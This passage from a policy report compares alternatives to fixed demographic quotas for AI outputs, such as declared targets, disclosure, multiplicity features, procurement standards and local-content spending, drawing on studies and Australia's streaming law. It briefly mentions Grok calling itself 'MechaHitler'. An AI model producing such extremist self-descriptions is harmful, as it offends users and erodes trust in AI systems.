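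Buyers can also apply their conditions unevenly. The three groups contrast the government's treatment of Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026 the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, which he had called a "woke company", whereas xAI won a defence contract of up to $200 million in July 2025, soon after Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Their comparison leaves out that Anthropic won a contract of the same size in the same round, and that its later dispute with the government also concerned military use of its models.

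## What could be required instead of a fixed share?

Instead of setting proportions itself, a government that wants AI outputs to be more representative could hold developers to their own targets, make them publish what their models produce, or require them to offer users more variety. It could also set conditions for the models it buys, or make companies pay for local material. The table applies the four tests to each option. The entries are inferences from how each rule would work, not trial results.

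| Option | Specify | Measure | Audit | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared target | Easy, because the developer supplies the number | As hard as for a quota | As hard as for a quota | Easy to punish a broken promise, hard to punish a weak one |
| Published results | Needs prompts and categories, but no target or tolerance | As hard as for a quota | An outsider can repeat the test | Only for missing or false reports |
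| Variety and user control | Easy for a button, hard for meaningful variety | Easy to count different answers, hard to judge whether the differences matter | An outsider can repeat requests | Easy for a missing feature, hard for an ineffective one |
| Purchasing standard | Easier, because the buyer knows the use | Needs fewer prompts | Before purchase and under the contract | The buyer can withhold payment |
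| Spending obligation | Easy for the amount, harder for what qualifies | From company accounts | A financial audit | Fines, if the company earns money in the country |

### Targets that developers choose

Under a declared-target rule, a developer would publish the shares it aims for, and an auditor would check the outputs against them. Nizam and Davis's *Who Defines Fairness?* describes a system that works this way, though it presents the system as a method, not a law. For each prompt, the system records the target shares, their sources and a confidence score. No population statistics exist for "a happy person", so the language model must report zero confidence. The system then aims for equal shares of six skin types unless the user chooses another target.

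Such a record would have helped the Firefly user who couldn't find out which target Adobe's system had applied to their pictures. Legislators would also not have to choose the target, which is the decision they are least likely to agree on. One developer could aim for the current workforce and another for equal shares, and buyers could choose between them. In the United States, a developer that picks its own number has a weaker complaint about compelled speech, although it could still object to having to declare a target at all.

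A developer could game the rule by setting its target at whatever its model already produces. One of the eight image models that Wei and colleagues tested showed women in 3 percent of its portraits. Its developer could announce a 3 percent target and pass without changing the model. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent biased targets. Embarrassment might deter a developer from publishing such a low number, but a regulator that banned low targets would be setting minimum shares again.

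### Publishing the results without a pass mark

A disclosure rule would make every developer run the same prompts and publish the output distributions. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) call for periodic checks on how varied new language models' answers are. Mucher and colleagues also prefer measurement to targets, mainly on legal grounds. Someone who wants equal shares and someone who wants shares that match the workforce could use the same published figures, so the regulator wouldn't have to choose between those goals.

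The rule would have to be compulsory, since OpenAI published gender figures for its image generator in March 2025 but not in its 2026 reports. It would also have to specify the answer format used in testing. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) finds that models give less varied answers in a rigid format meant for other software than in chat. A shopping app that requests recommendations in that format may therefore get a narrower range than figures published for chat suggest.

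No single measure of variety suits every request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that counting different words can miss whether two answers differ in a way that matters to the user. Two recipes, for example, may share few words but describe the same dish. Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the published tests to things that are easy to count, such as which countries recommended films come from.

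Companies can also withhold bad results, as some employers apparently did under New York's hiring-software law. Testing by the regulator would prevent that but would take staff and money.

### Giving users more variety

In *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* (2023), the legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry proposes that AI rules include a principle she calls multiplicity. It means exposing users to a range of possible answers, or at least alerting them that other answers exist. She is concerned with questions that have no single right answer, such as which television series are good. Each mainstream answer may be reasonable, but millions of similar answers could narrow what people know about.

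She argues that existing principles miss this problem. Someone who gets a sensible recipe is unlikely to ask how the model was trained, so transparency does little. Recommending *The Sopranos* isn't discrimination, so anti-bias rules don't apply. Personalisation might give a fan of Scandinavian drama a Scandinavian series, but it would still hide the alternatives.

Her proposals range from small design changes to public investment:

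- a button that generates another answer
- tentative wording that acknowledges other views
- training data from more cultures and languages
- competing models, including some that the state funds, so that people can get a "second AI opinion"

Shur-Ofry considers two legal routes. One would give AI companies a duty of loyalty to their users, like a lawyer's duty to a client, that includes multiplicity. But a user who received a useful recipe would struggle to prove harm. The simpler route is to write multiplicity into AI regulation and company codes.

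*Growing a Tail* tested several of these ideas on eight language models between July 2023 and February 2024. The researchers asked each model ten times for three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting, which produced about 30 names per question from each model. For comparison, they took the first ten replies to the same questions on the social network X.

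The table shows how many different names appeared, on average, for the six models whose randomness the researchers could adjust.

| | Different people | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Low randomness | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| High randomness | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Low randomness, with a request for "diverse perspectives" | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| High randomness and the request | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Ten people on X | 25 | 27 |

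The two simple changes together roughly tripled the variety, and the researchers found no substantial rise in errors. The models' replies were still much less varied than the human ones, but people on X can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, which would exaggerate the gap. The models tested are also several generations old.

The results cast doubt on whether a "try again" button would give users more varied answers. The two other models, GPT-4 and Gemini, ran in their ordinary chat products, and ten attempts produced an average of only five different people. Pressing the button nine times would probably have brought up the same few names. A developer could comply with a rule that required the button, or a stock sentence saying that opinions differ, and still give users much the same answers. A better rule would require a minimum number of different answers in repeated tests.

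Even real variety may not be the kind a government wants. When randomness was high and the prompt asked for diverse perspectives, the share of women among the historical figures rose from 17 to 30 percent. But the television series remained almost entirely English-language under every condition. A country that required variety to get more of its own culture into the answers could instead get a wider range of American shows.

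Asking several models has a similar limit. At low randomness, the six models together named only ten different people in 180 answers. With both changes, they named 37. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) uses the term "false plurality" for several models that seem independent but give the same narrow set of answers. Competition could still help if the models differ, though few people are likely to ask six models about television. *LLMartini* (2025) found that people try several models when the answers vary in content or style, and need only one or two to check a fact.

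### Standards for schools and public bodies

A public buyer can set conditions on the AI systems it buys without regulating what anyone else uses. The US government already does this for political neutrality. Mucher and colleagues would leave the choice of a demographic target to schools and similar institutions.

The best argument for this approach is that the buyer knows what the model is for. A school system could take 200 prompts from its own lessons and require a range of people in pictures of future careers and accuracy in pictures of the past. It could test the classroom version before paying and again after each update. Schools with different aims could choose different standards.

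In the US, M-26-04 sets no score, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has changed any model's answers. GSA dropped most of its neutrality wording after objections. If one of the world's largest buyers struggled to agree on terms, a single school district would have even less bargaining power, but districts could buy jointly and share the cost of testing.

A seller might also build a balanced version for schools and leave its public product unchanged. That would be a success for the school, but it would not help children who use the public version at home.

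### Paying for local material

Australia requires large streaming services to spend a minimum amount on new local programmes. Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment* (2025) took effect on 5 December 2025 and covers services with at least a million paying subscribers in the country. Each must spend the equivalent of 10 percent of its programme budget for Australia on new local drama, children's, documentary, arts or educational programmes. It may instead choose, for three years at a time, to spend 7.5 percent of its Australian revenue on them.

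The revenue option is cheaper whenever a service's programme budget exceeds three-quarters of its revenue. Netflix reported more than A$1.4 billion of income in Australia in 2024–25, according to The Queenslander's *Netflix billions fuel Australia’s entertainment boom* (2026). If all of that counted as revenue under the law, Netflix would owe about A$105 million a year. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 32, 2025-26*, ten independent and minor-party members of parliament had asked for 20 percent of revenue. For Netflix, that would be about A$280 million.

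Accountants can check most of this. A service that doesn't spend enough has two more years to make up the difference, after which a court can fine it up to ten times the original requirement, or more if that amount is small. The regulator can also counter some kinds of evasion. If a service overpays a related company for a programme, the regulator can substitute a reasonable price, and if an owner splits one service into several small ones, the regulator can treat them as one.

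Because the requirement counts spending rather than titles, a service gains little from making the cheap filler that British film quotas encouraged. But it could spend the whole amount on one expensive production, or on New Zealand programmes, which count as they do under Australia's television quota.

It is too early to say whether the law works. It first covers 2025, so no service can be fined for underspending until the end of 2027, and the official review starts only after four years. The effect will be hard to measure even then. Mediaweek's *Streaming investment in Australian content surges* reported that spending had already risen 40 percent before the rule applied, and an industry representative called the law an answer to "a problem that doesn't exist". But services may have spent more because they expected the law.

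Supporters of the law can point to the low starting share of Australian works, which was 4.1 percent of Netflix's catalogue and 0.2 percent of Disney+'s, according to Limelight's *Streaming quotas pass into Australian law*. The law doesn't require services to make Australian stories easy to find, and it exempts services with fewer than a million subscribers, although the government says it will guarantee access to those stories on every service.

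A country could require large AI developers to spend a share of their local revenue on text, recordings and models in its own languages. Governments could also pay directly. Australia is giving its public broadcaster, the ABC, an extra A$50 million over three years, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *New Australian content laws*. Shur-Ofry sees publicly funded language models as a counterpart to public broadcasting, because private developers have little commercial reason to put diversity first.

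The amount would be easy to specify, but developers and regulators would probably dispute which spending qualifies. A developer might count part of an ordinary training run as work on the local language, or donate access to its own model and value it at the full retail price. Australia's power to correct prices between related companies would not cover every such case. The rule could also require developers to fund several recipients. Australia's draft law on payments for news would similarly require platforms to reach deals with at least eight media companies, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia to make tech companies pay more outlets for content* (2026).

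### Would the outputs change?

Supporters of quotas object that publishing figures or funding local work doesn't change the final output. An opinion article in The Point, *For Aussie music, the valve works one way. The talent doesn't*, similarly argues that although Australian music has never done better abroad, content requirements are still needed to make streaming services promote it at home.

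The evidence on disclosure is mixed. On French television, the share of people perceived as non-white barely changed over ten years of published figures, although it might have fallen without them. Google's image results for "CEO" became more balanced after researchers publicised the problem, but those for "CEO United States" did not, so publicity may mainly improve results for the specific searches it covers.

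The objection is stronger for spending. A developer can pay for a collection of Welsh stories and never train on it. Even if the developer does, the output may not reflect the data, since a model can exaggerate imbalances in its training data. A publicly funded model would avoid the first problem, but it would help only if people used it. The public station in Richardson's radio model raised local listening as much as a quota did. But his listeners could divide their time freely between stations, and people may be slower to change chatbots.

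If a model writes poor Welsh because it was trained on too little of it, a quota for Welsh answers would only produce more poor Welsh. Funding better Welsh training data might improve the answers people already ask for.

The objection is much weaker against declared targets and purchasing standards, because an auditor checks the outputs directly. The result then depends on how demanding the target or contract is.

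### A more demanding proposal

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that remedies such as consumer choice and public consultation will fail because they rely on people noticing the harm. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changes a culture, the people in it may see nothing to object to. Sahoo therefore wants governments to act before the change happens.

The framework starts with an index of how far people still control their culture. It is a weighted average of four scores, each from 0 to 1:

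- production, the share of people's attention that goes to human-made works
- selection, the share of decisions about what to distribute that humans meaningfully oversee
- participation, the share of social time that people spend with other people instead of AI
- diversity, the variety of AI output compared with that of human work

Companies with a wide cultural reach would report every quarter. A large fall in any score within a year would trigger a review in which the company would have to justify itself. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set the weights and minimum scores, and their decisions would bind regulators. Outside auditors would check the cultural mix of training data, and new kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release.

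The diversity score has an exact formula:

diversity = the smaller of 1 and (entropy of AI output ÷ entropy of human work)

Entropy here is unscaled, but like the scaled version, it ignores which group has which share. Suppose people in a region produce 80 percent of their works in French and 20 percent in English, while AI models produce the reverse. The entropies are equal, so the models get a perfect diversity score. A minimum score can also be very permissive. If human work is split evenly between two languages and the minimum is 0.5, a model can produce 88 percent of its output in one language and still pass.

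The other scores would be harder to measure. Sahoo proposes estimating social time from surveys and records from people's devices, which would intrude on far more of their lives than an audit of pictures. The production score requires distinguishing human works from AI works, and many works are now made by people using AI.

Sahoo offers proofs that the framework would limit the harm, but describes them as analytical results that still need testing. One shows that a new kind of AI product does no cultural harm while it awaits permission, because nobody can use it yet. Another shows that a minimum diversity score rules out complete uniformity, but only if governments enforce it. If AI also made human culture less varied, the standard of comparison would fall too, so the assemblies would have to reset the minimum.

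The assemblies could also decide that they like what AI is doing to their culture. Sahoo accepts that this choice would have to stand under the framework, even as the scores fell.
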